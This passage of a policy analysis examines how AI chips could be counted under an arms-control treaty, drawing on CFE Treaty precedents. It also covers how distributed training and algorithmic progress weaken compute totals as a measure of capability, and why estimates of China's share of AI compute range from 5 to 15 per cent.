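Rented compute does badly on all four parts of distinguishability. Military and civilian users have the same chips, made in the same factories and often housed in the same buildings. On conversion speed, the JWCC requirement of ten seconds must be among the shortest for any military equipment. Integration is also high, since companies in almost every industry use AI chips. On this reading, military compute belongs in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI itself to end up there. They argue that telling military AI systems from civilian ones would require examining their inner workings, which states would refuse to allow for fear of revealing other secrets.

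Their evidence supports applying this to chips only indirectly. They left microprocessors out of the study because they are components rather than weapons. They thought most of the technologies they left out would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and noted that no international agreement limits them. But they also pointed out that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements proves little. States may now have more to gain from limiting AI chips, which the United States already restricts through export rules and which Scher and colleagues want a treaty to monitor.

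The dead zone also contains only five cases. For one of them, motor vehicles, the study records no agreement and no serious attempt at one. States did ban another, biological weapons, though without any means of verification. That leaves cyber weapons, drones and space weapons as the clear failures. The record of the space talks is persuasive because officials gave both of the predicted reasons at the time, but three failures are weak evidence that the obstacles to controlling AI are insurmountable.

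The argument also depends on what inspectors are trying to find out. To produce a separate military total, they must know who is using each chip and perhaps for what, so both of Vaynman and Volpe's problems apply in full. They don't need to know who uses the chips if they are counting all the AI chips in a data centre. They would learn the number of chips and something about the building, but they wouldn't have to read any code or see any customer's data.

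Nuclear inspections provide a partial precedent. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors account for the material at civilian sites instead of looking only for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted this because nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy. AI chips have many more uses, but large clusters sit in a limited number of expensive buildings, so inspecting them is probably more intrusive than inspecting nuclear plants and less intrusive than inspecting every drone factory. The difficulty of separating military from civilian computing therefore seems to be a strong objection to counting only military compute, but a much weaker one to counting all AI chips. A limit on all AI chips would also restrict civilian users, which states have usually tried to avoid.

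Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with technologies in the dead zone. For example, an agreement might ban a certain kind of attack, whatever computers the attacker used. That would avoid counting, but other states could respond only after the damage was done.

### How the CFE Treaty handled look-alikes

Some military computers are much easier to identify. The CFE negotiators had to distinguish troop carriers from similar-looking vehicles used as ambulances, command posts or radio vehicles. They called these vehicles "look-alikes" and did not count them towards the limits.

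The treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types*, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, lists look-alikes separately from troop carriers. The lightly armoured MT-LB could belong on either list, and states had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to convert it into a look-alike by altering its interior. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, which the Federation also reproduces, inspectors could visit declared sites, including places that regularly held look-alikes.

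When a host said that a vehicle was a look-alike, inspectors could check that an infantry squad would not fit inside. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* in UK law allowed them to have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, while the host covered any sensitive equipment. The inspection settled the question with little risk to either side, because inspectors could see from the space inside what the vehicle could be used for, and converting it back took work.

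A shared server has no equivalent of the missing seats, but the treaty's method of listing doubtful items separately, without counting them as weapons, would work for data centres. A state could declare the chips reserved for its armed forces as military holdings. It could separately list the shared data centres where its armed forces are customers, with the number of chips their contracts allow them to use.

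Some chips are reserved for the armed forces. The Department of Defense required each JWCC company to have at least three data centres at every classification level within 18 months. Only US citizens with security clearances can work on the secret and top secret systems. The department also required a computer that a soldier can carry or fit to a vehicle, and a transportable data centre for places such as airfields and aircraft carriers. The companies must report orders for such equipment and how many devices have been lost, destroyed or broken, much as armies keep track of tanks.

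Classified data centres would fall into the same category as armoured vehicles in Vaynman and Volpe's classification, being easy to identify but sensitive to inspect. Inspectors could count the servers while the host covered labels and screens. They would have to count chips reserved for military use, whoever owned them, because cloud companies may own the servers in a classified data centre. Classified data centres could also be hard to distinguish from outside, because JWCC allows them on the same site as unclassified ones.

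### How much would a military count capture?

Computers fitted to weapons may be numerous, but they add little compute. Suppose a country has 5,000 H100s in classified data centres and 10,000 drones, each with a chip a fiftieth as fast as an H100. The drones add only 200 H100-equivalents, so the country would declare 5,200 as military. That total excludes the chips in the shared cloud region, which we assume are also H100s.

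In a normal year its armed forces also use 2,000 shared chips, so the declaration covers 72 per cent of the total. In a crisis they use 30,000 shared chips, and the declaration covers only 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but coverage will fall sharply wherever armed forces rely on shared capacity for emergencies. Real governments don't publish the split, and the Pentagon's AI inventory wouldn't provide it, because it lists activities rather than chips.

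The count would also leave out the chips used to train commercial models. A developer may use tens of thousands of chips for months to train a model that the armed forces then run on a few hundred. The declaration would include those few hundred if they were in a classified data centre, but not the chips used for training.

A count of dedicated chips would probably capture most of the AI in weapons and much of the classified work. Both are important parts of military AI, so another state would have good reason to want the figure. But the count would miss most of the extra capacity available in a crisis and nearly all the compute behind commercial models. A treaty limiting dedicated chips would also give governments a reason to move any work they could into the shared cloud, so the declared total could fall while military use of AI grew.

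## Does a larger compute total mean more capability?

Condition 5 requires that more items mean more of what the total is meant to measure. A country's total compute is a fair guide to how much work its AI can do in a day, but a much poorer guide to how good a model its developers can train, because training a model requires many chips to work together.

### Why two clusters don't make one

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s in one city and 10,000 in another. A register would count 20,000 chips, but the developer can use them as 20,000 chips in a single training run only if the link between the cities is fast enough.

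The simplest way to divide the run is data parallelism. Each cluster keeps a complete copy of the model and processes half of each batch, the text the model learns from in one step. The cluster uses its half to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers for how much to adjust each parameter. The clusters then send each other their gradients, average them and adjust both copies in the same way before starting the next batch. Without this exchange, they would produce two different models, each trained on half the data.

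Exchanging data between the two clusters can take far longer than the calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens to train V3, the 671-billion-parameter model from which it made R1. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a batch that size needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one cluster would finish it in 3.5 seconds and the two together in 1.75.

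At two bytes per parameter, the gradient would then take 18 minutes to cross the 10-gigabit link over which a thief could copy R1 in nine minutes. The chips would be idle for nearly all that time, so adding the second cluster would make training about 300 times slower. Unless the chips could keep calculating during the exchange, the developer would need a link more than 600 times as fast to gain anything from the second cluster.

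Chips inside a cluster exchange data even more often, because developers also divide up the model and its individual calculations. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta keeps the most demanding of this traffic within one zone of a building. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of 2024, no developer could efficiently do a run of more than about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months, even at a single site, because moving data in a larger run would take longer than the arithmetic.

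### Training across distant sites

Developers can connect distant sites by building faster links or by exchanging data less often. Meta has built faster links over fairly short distances. It trained Llama 3 in one building, but trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips spread over several. Li and colleagues report that the chips stayed busy even though the links between buildings had only an eighth to a third of the bandwidth of those inside. Only 11 per cent of the traffic went between buildings. Meta now wants to connect regions more than 200 kilometres apart, using links that are slower and lose data over 20 times as often as those within a building.

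Dedicated fibre could probably support training over much longer distances. Epoch AI worked out how to train a 72-trillion-parameter model at 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the sites could exchange gradients in under a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5 per cent longer than at a single site. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built such a network, but Nvidia has trained a smaller model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

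A method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) lets sites exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 500, before the sites combine their changes. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. The resulting model is somewhat worse because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that longer gaps make this worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute. At that rate, eight sites with 10,000 chips each would train a model about as well as one site with 53,000.

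Google DeepMind's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), may reduce this loss. The sites no longer wait for each other, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training.

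In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared their distributed training method with conventional training on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found similar test scores at each size. They also combined two types of Google chip in one run. But the largest model in the comparison had about a seventy-fifth as many parameters as R1, so the results are only moderate evidence about the largest training runs.

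A company with its own fibre can now come fairly close to using separate clusters as one. Chips that belong to different owners and have only ordinary internet connections are much harder to combine. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained that way had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI found that the compute used in such projects was growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the leading developers, but didn't expect them to catch up this decade. A national total includes the chips of many rival owners, who have little reason to pool them unless a government forces them to.

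### Work that divides easily

Inference is much easier to divide. A user's request goes to one group of chips with a copy of the model, and that group can process it without communicating with the others. Two sites with 10,000 chips each can therefore serve about as many users as one site with 20,000, provided each site has enough linked chips to hold the model.

Training increasingly includes inference too. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The chips that generate attempts can be almost anywhere and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, used more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines to generate attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model. These chips did four times as much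 computing as those that updated the weights.

If a run with the same proportions needed 100,000 chips, only 20,000 would have to be closely linked. A national total is therefore becoming a better guide to training capacity than it was when developers spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training.

### How much compute one developer can use

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that "concentrated capabilities" matter, not national compute totals. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But it argued that China needed only enough chips in one place for at least one Chinese developer to match the leading American developers.

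The count is a little uncertain. The projection gives China a total of 4.8 million chips, but the items it lists add up to 4.6 million: 790,000 older Nvidia chips made for China, 1.9 million newer ones and 1.9 million from Huawei. It excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But an error of a few hundred thousand hardly affects the argument, because China had enough chips for many clusters the size of the largest American training cluster at the time, which had about 100,000 chips by CSIS's figures.

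Suppose country A has 10 million identical chips, divided equally among 20 developers, while country B has 3 million and gives one developer a million of them. B's largest developer has twice as many chips as any developer in A, so B could train the larger model even though its total is less than a third of A's.

Real totals are also spread over many sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, while the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of that. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. China has also been building large clusters. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

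The argument gets weaker as training runs get larger. No developer can use more chips than its country has or can rent, and CSIS expected a single leading model to need millions by 2030. China would then have to commit most of the stock projected for 2025 to one run, so the total would matter. Concentrating chips in one training run also leaves fewer to serve users or support other developers.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected China's best models to match American ones that year, even though China had far less compute. But it argued that the United States' larger stock of compute would still be a major advantage, including in using AI throughout the economy. That seems right, because many separate clusters can do as much everyday work as one enormous cluster.

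### Idle chips and poor software

The useful output of a stock of chips also depends on how much of the time they are busy and how close to peak speed they run. If 100,000 chips are busy 90 per cent of the time at 40 per cent of peak speed, they do as much work as 36,000 chips always running at peak speed. If they are busy 60 per cent of the time at 25 per cent of peak speed, they do as much as 15,000. A register would show the same total in both cases. This matters for China because its data centres reportedly stand idle more often.

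Larger clusters can lose more of their time to failures, because in standard training one broken chip can stop all the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this, assuming that each chip failed once a year on average. Even when the system could continue without broken chips, a cluster of 150,000 chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time, and one of 1.2 million only 58 per cent. Eight times as many chips therefore did only about five times as much work. Dividing the larger cluster into eight independent groups raised its useful time to 88 per cent.

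The assumed failure rate was high. The interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3 come to about one per chip every six years. A cluster would lose less time at that rate, but clusters have grown a great deal since then.

Better software can raise output without adding chips. Li and colleagues found ways to divide the work between buildings that made training up to 65 per cent faster than Meta's existing arrangement. The best way depended on the model: with very limited bandwidth between sites, one method was 28 per cent faster for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, while the other was 49 per cent faster for a model that uses only some of them. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, says flexible software made a trillion-parameter run possible on shared European machines, although people had thought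 their links made this unworkable.

Poor software reduces the amount of useful work a chip does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips while they can get them. A Chinese chip with the same peak speed as an H100 may therefore do less, even though the two count equally in H100-equivalents.

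### The same capability from less compute

Algorithmic progress is a larger problem, because developers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put models' results from many tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

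With a sixfold yearly gain, a fixed amount of compute is equivalent to 36 times as much after two years. The table shows the effect on a country whose stock stays at 100,000 H100-equivalents and on a training run that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today.

| Years from now | Today's equivalent of 100,000 H100-equivalents | Compute for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
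| 1 | 600,000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 2 | 3,600,000 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

The country would report the same total three times, although its developers could train far more capable models by the third report than at the first. The compute needed for the run would fall below the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within two years, and would then be less than Scher and colleagues estimate for R1. A country could also scrap five-sixths of its chips and, a year later, train a model as good as it could have trained before.

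Most countries' compute is growing as well. If the world's stock of compute increases 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, their combined effect is a 15- to 20-fold increase. A yearly register of chips would record only the growth in compute, which is the smaller of the two factors.

As with growth in chips, comparisons between countries hold up better than totals, as long as their developers know the same methods. But a lead in algorithms can offset a lead in chips. The United States has about seven times China's share of the AI compute delivered since 2022. At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress would match that lead in about 13 months. A Chinese developer whose methods were 13 months ahead could in principle do as much with China's compute as an American developer could with the United States'. That would be an unusually long lead, since methods spread through papers,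 open models and staff who change jobs.

The sixfold figure is an average based on test results, and the gain will differ between tasks and between large and small models. Compute also helps developers find better algorithms, because they need it to run experiments that test new ideas. A country with more compute may therefore improve its algorithms faster, so the total still matters for capability, though less directly than a simple count suggests.

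### The dispute over "bean counts"

Tank totals arguably had much the same weaknesses, and states counted tanks anyway. In November 1988, NATO published *Conventional Forces in Europe*, which listed 51,500 tanks for the Warsaw Pact and 16,424 for NATO, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. The two sides had not agreed on what to count, and in January 1989 the Pact published its own figures of 59,470 tanks for itself and 30,690 for NATO, a ratio of 1.9 to 1.

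Critics had long complained that such "bean counts" would mislead even if the figures were right. The US senator Carl Levin argued in *Beyond the Bean Count* (1988) that a realistic assessment also had to consider factors such as weapon quality, training, readiness and the reliability of allies. Several of these favoured NATO.

The US Army had already tried to account for quality. In the 1970s, its analysts developed a score that added up all of a unit's weapons:

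score = sum of *n* × *e* × *w*

where *n* is the number of weapons of one type, *e* is that type's effectiveness compared with a standard weapon of the same kind, and *w* is the importance of that kind of weapon. Dividing a unit's score by that of an American armoured division gave its strength in armoured division equivalents. The method resembles H100-equivalents, with an armoured division in place of the H100.

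In an invented example, the standard division has 300 tanks and 100 artillery pieces, all with an effectiveness of 1. Tanks have a weight of 100 and artillery pieces 80, so the division scores 38,000. An opposing division has 330 older tanks with an effectiveness of 0.7 and 120 artillery pieces at 0.9. It scores 31,740, or 0.84 armoured division equivalents, although it has more of both weapons. If the analysts rated its tanks at 0.9 instead, it would slightly outscore the standard division.

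The scores therefore made disagreements about quality explicit without settling them. In *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982), the political scientist John Mearsheimer used armoured division equivalents to argue that the Pact's lead in Central Europe was much smaller than simple counts implied. The Congressional Budget Office also used them in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (1988), but warned that they left out factors such as training and supply. The political scientist Eliot Cohen objected in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988) that the optimists' methods paid too little attention to how the Soviet Union planned to fight.

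Most of the problems with compute had a counterpart in this dispute. Idle chips are like tanks without crews, and poor software is like poor training. Concentration mattered for tanks too. Mearsheimer argued that an attacker needed a large advantage where it tried to break through, and that terrain limited how many forces it could fit there. In these respects AI differs from tanks only in degree, and the difference may be small for a developer with good links between its sites. The CFE Treaty's negotiators knew about the dispute and still chose plain counts.

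Algorithmic progress comes closer to a difference in kind between chips and tanks. Tanks improved too, but that meant fitting each one with a new gun or thicker armour, or replacing it with a newer type. This took years, and other states could often see the change and raise the tank's effectiveness score. A better algorithm can improve the output of every chip a developer has within days, with no visible change to the chips. A chip's effectiveness score would therefore have to depend on what its user knows, not just on the type of chip.

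The CFE Treaty could keep the same ceiling on tanks year after year. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a treaty that limited compute to hold AI capability steady would have to lower its ceiling by five-sixths every year. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall to about 2,800 in two years.

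## How well can a country's AI chips be counted today?

Despite the problems with units and attribution, chips are easier to count than most other parts of AI, because few companies can make them and most of the fast ones are in large buildings that inspectors could visit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can detect compute, measure it and deny it to others, which is much harder with data or algorithms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty need not be harder than checking the nuclear treaties that states have managed to verify.

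No inspectors have yet counted chips under a treaty. Current national totals come from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and government statements, and they often conflict.

### Counting at the factory and in the data centre

A count could start at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out how few companies it would have to cover. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. With these companies' records, inspectors could keep a ledger for each country:

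chips at the end of the year = chips at the start + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

A state could keep a ledger of the chips it gains and loses, much as the CFE Treaty's members reported the tanks that had entered and left service. If inspectors found fewer chips than the ledger implied, the state would have to explain the difference.

The ledger would be least reliable for chips that China makes itself. Records from Taiwan wouldn't be enough to count them. ChinaTalk found shipment figures for nine Chinese makers of AI chips besides Huawei, and it attributes about half of the compute inside China to domestic companies, so mistakes about these chips could greatly affect China's total. They would hardly affect the world total, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

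Inspectors could also count chips where they are installed, without checking every one. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and lists their serial numbers. Inspectors pick *n* numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the list is false, their chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 1 per cent of the list is false, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance, and the chance would be almost the same for a list of a million chips. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors could pick racks at random and check whether the chips in them are on the list.

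These ideas are popular among people who design AI treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, and seven included a registry of chip locations.

A registry could also use messages from the chips. In one method, a trusted computer sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses whether such location checks are practical and worthwhile for enforcing export controls. These checks would show roughly where a known chip was, but a chip that was switched off or lacked the feature wouldn't reply.

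### What outsiders have found so far

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much people can find without inspections. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to named companies, and has identified data centres that hold 15 per cent of them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

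Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The 15.7 million figure also fits, because five large American companies own 71 per cent of the total, or 14.3 million, and CoreWeave and xAI add about 850,000 and 550,000.

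The Chinese figure of 1.12 million can also be checked against ChinaTalk's list of the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that China has bought, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. The list adds up to 3.2 million chips, nearly half of them slow H20s, but only 1.16 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure is close to the second total and would be far too low as a number of chips.

The mistake doesn't affect the percentages, as long as readers read them as shares of computing power. It matters more when Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the largest cluster someone could be hiding. They think further research could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 B200s or nearly 7 million H20s, so inspectors would have to look for very different buildings depending on the chip.

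Epoch AI estimated chip ownership mostly from sales figures, without following individual chips to their buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI adjusted those shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' spending on equipment. It then converted the revenue into chips, adding 3 to 6 per cent because the largest buyers probably pay lower prices. This seems a sound way to estimate how many chips Microsoft owns, but it doesn't identify individual chips or show where they are.

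The method works best when a company publishes a lot of data. CoreWeave reported that during 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of computing equipment, or 1,472 watts per chip. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI divided the new power by the likely consumption of the chips on sale at the time. This gave an estimate of 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A second estimate, based on the ratio of compute to power at another large data centre, was 734,000, only 6 per cent lower.

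Most countries have no company like CoreWeave to measure. Epoch AI's ownership data cover American companies and a single Chinese group, so the holdings of companies from every other country are somewhere in the 3.36 million, along with those of smaller American companies. Nvidia has said that its sales to government-backed projects outside the United States went mainly to Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, but it hasn't published a figure for each country. Anyone estimating the French or British total would have almost no data to start from.

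### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Inspectors can sample the chips on a list, but they also need to know whether the list omits whole buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding omitted buildings is the part of verification most likely to fail as sites get smaller. They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

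Data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment seldom found beside such a small building. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a smaller site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

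The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might reveal smaller sites. They also warn that a state might succeed in hiding a data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

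Small sites are a bigger problem for a treaty that bans certain training runs than for a national total. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a single missed building could be enough to break its rules. Missing the same building would make a national total too low only by the computing power inside it. A state hiding a million H100-equivalents in sites of less than 10,000 each would need more than 100 sites, all with staff, suppliers and power connections.

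The effect also depends on the size of the country's known stock. A hundred hidden sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would add less than 1 per cent to the American total, but 9 per cent to the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies.

Electricity records could help if utilities cooperated, because data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, but bitcoin mines do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 1,000 H100s per megawatt, an analyst who mistook them all for AI data centres would overestimate the American total by about 10 million H100-equivalents.

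Even when analysts find the right building, they measure its power or cooling and have to work out the number of chips from that. According to Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave, each H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including its share of other computing equipment, and each B200 needs about 2,080. A building with 100 megawatts for computing could therefore hold about 68,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s. The B200s would have as much computing power as 120,000 H100s, so mistaking one chip for the other could make an estimate of the building's computing power wrong by a factor of 1.8.

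Analysts can reduce this error when they know which company supplied the chips. For example, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### China's official total

China's government publishes its own figure for what it calls intelligent computing power, measured in EFLOPS (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s). Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's total as 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (闫, 2026) gives a later figure of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, based on official data that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology appears to have released.

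Neither report gives the precision. The table divides each total by an H100's peak speed at three possible precisions.

| Assumed precision | H100 speed (trillion operations per second) | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million H100s | 1.1 million H100s |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 million H100s | 2.2 million H100s |
| 32-bit | 67 | 24 million H100s | 33 million H100s |

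Other estimates suggest which precision the government probably used. If it used 32 bits, China alone would have had more compute at the end of 2025 than the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. That can't be right unless Epoch AI has missed most of the world's chips. At 8 bits, China would have had less than the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies, an estimate that excludes smuggled chips.

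The 16-bit figure of 1.6 million is much closer to other estimates. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Judging by the size of the numbers, the government most likely used 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is still possible if the official count missed many data centres. A reader who wrongly assumed 32 bits would overstate China's compute about fifteenfold.

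China's official total rose by 37 per cent in six months. At that rate it would grow 1.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.5- to 3.3-fold for the world, so China's share would fall. But the two official totals behind that growth rate seem to come from different agencies, which may not have counted the same facilities, and a small difference in coverage would noticeably change the rate.

闫 also reports that computing facilities across the country had an overall utilisation rate of 71.4 per cent. That rate includes facilities with ordinary servers, and AI data centres could be well above or below it. Multiplying it by 2,185 EFLOPS, which gives 1,560 EFLOPS, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how much AI capacity was in use. The published rate also doesn't distinguish between chips that customers have rented and chips that are calculating.

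China's government can observe some of the country's computing capacity directly. According to Global Times, a national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can assign work to 110 EFLOPS. That is 7 per cent of the official total for the end of 2025, so the platform's ability to assign work does little to confirm the rest. Foreign governments can't check either capacity figure without access to the facilities or their records.

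### Why estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent

Epoch AI's datasets have put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15 per cent, just over 5 per cent and about 10 per cent. The figures cover different chips and dates.

The 15 per cent comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced a dataset of large clusters by location. Researchers compiled it from public information, so it covers only the clusters that people had written about. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

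The dataset can give China the highest share despite missing many Chinese clusters, because it also misses clusters elsewhere. If it misses a larger fraction of those, it overstates China's share. For example, if China had 10 per cent of the world's compute, and researchers found a sixth of China's but only a tenth of everyone else's, China's share of the dataset would be about 16 per cent. The date also matters, since Epoch AI found that the share of compute owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time.

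The figure of just over 5 per cent is for ownership at the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers.

The October 2026 figure of about 10 per cent relies on customs records for imported chips. As 何 explains, almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can follow them from there to other countries. This comes closer to counting chips by location, but it measures deliveries since 2022, not the chips working on a particular day.

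Some chips enter China without being properly recorded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The top of that range exceeds Epoch AI's figure for all the chips Chinese companies had bought openly from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

Adding the missing categories to the ownership figure shows how much each could matter.

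| Compute at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies (Epoch AI) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| From smaller Chinese chipmakers (ChinaTalk) | 0.20 | 1.32 |
| Smuggled into China (Epoch AI) | 0.29–1.6 | 1.6–2.9 |
| Used remotely in other countries (ChinaTalk) | 0.6–1.8 | 2.2–4.7 |

The compute inside China would then be 1.6 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 to 14 per cent of the world's total, a range that includes Epoch AI's 10 per cent. Smuggled chips and small chipmakers could therefore account for the whole difference between Epoch AI's figures of 5 and 10 per cent. The official total, if it refers to 16-bit performance, is at the bottom of the range. This might be because the government missed some chips or because smuggling was near Epoch AI's lower estimate, but the numbers are too rough to tell which.

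ChinaTalk estimates the compute that China can use, including remotely, at 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging because the two analysts compared their work only after they had finished, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

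New evidence can change these estimates quickly. ChinaTalk first estimated that smugglers brought 240,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. It raised the estimate to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of illegally diverting chips. Most of the uncertainty about remote use comes from missing customer records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would give a figure.

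Customs records also have gaps. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

This kind of mismatch can cause the same chips to be counted in two countries. If analysts calculated each country's stock as its recorded imports minus its recorded exports, the missing $3.2 billion of servers would remain in Malaysia's total and also appear in China's. Using one country's records for both sides of each shipment would avoid the double counting, but analysts would have to decide which country's records to trust. The example suggests that a customs-based share may include some smuggled chips, since Chinese officials recorded the servers as imports.

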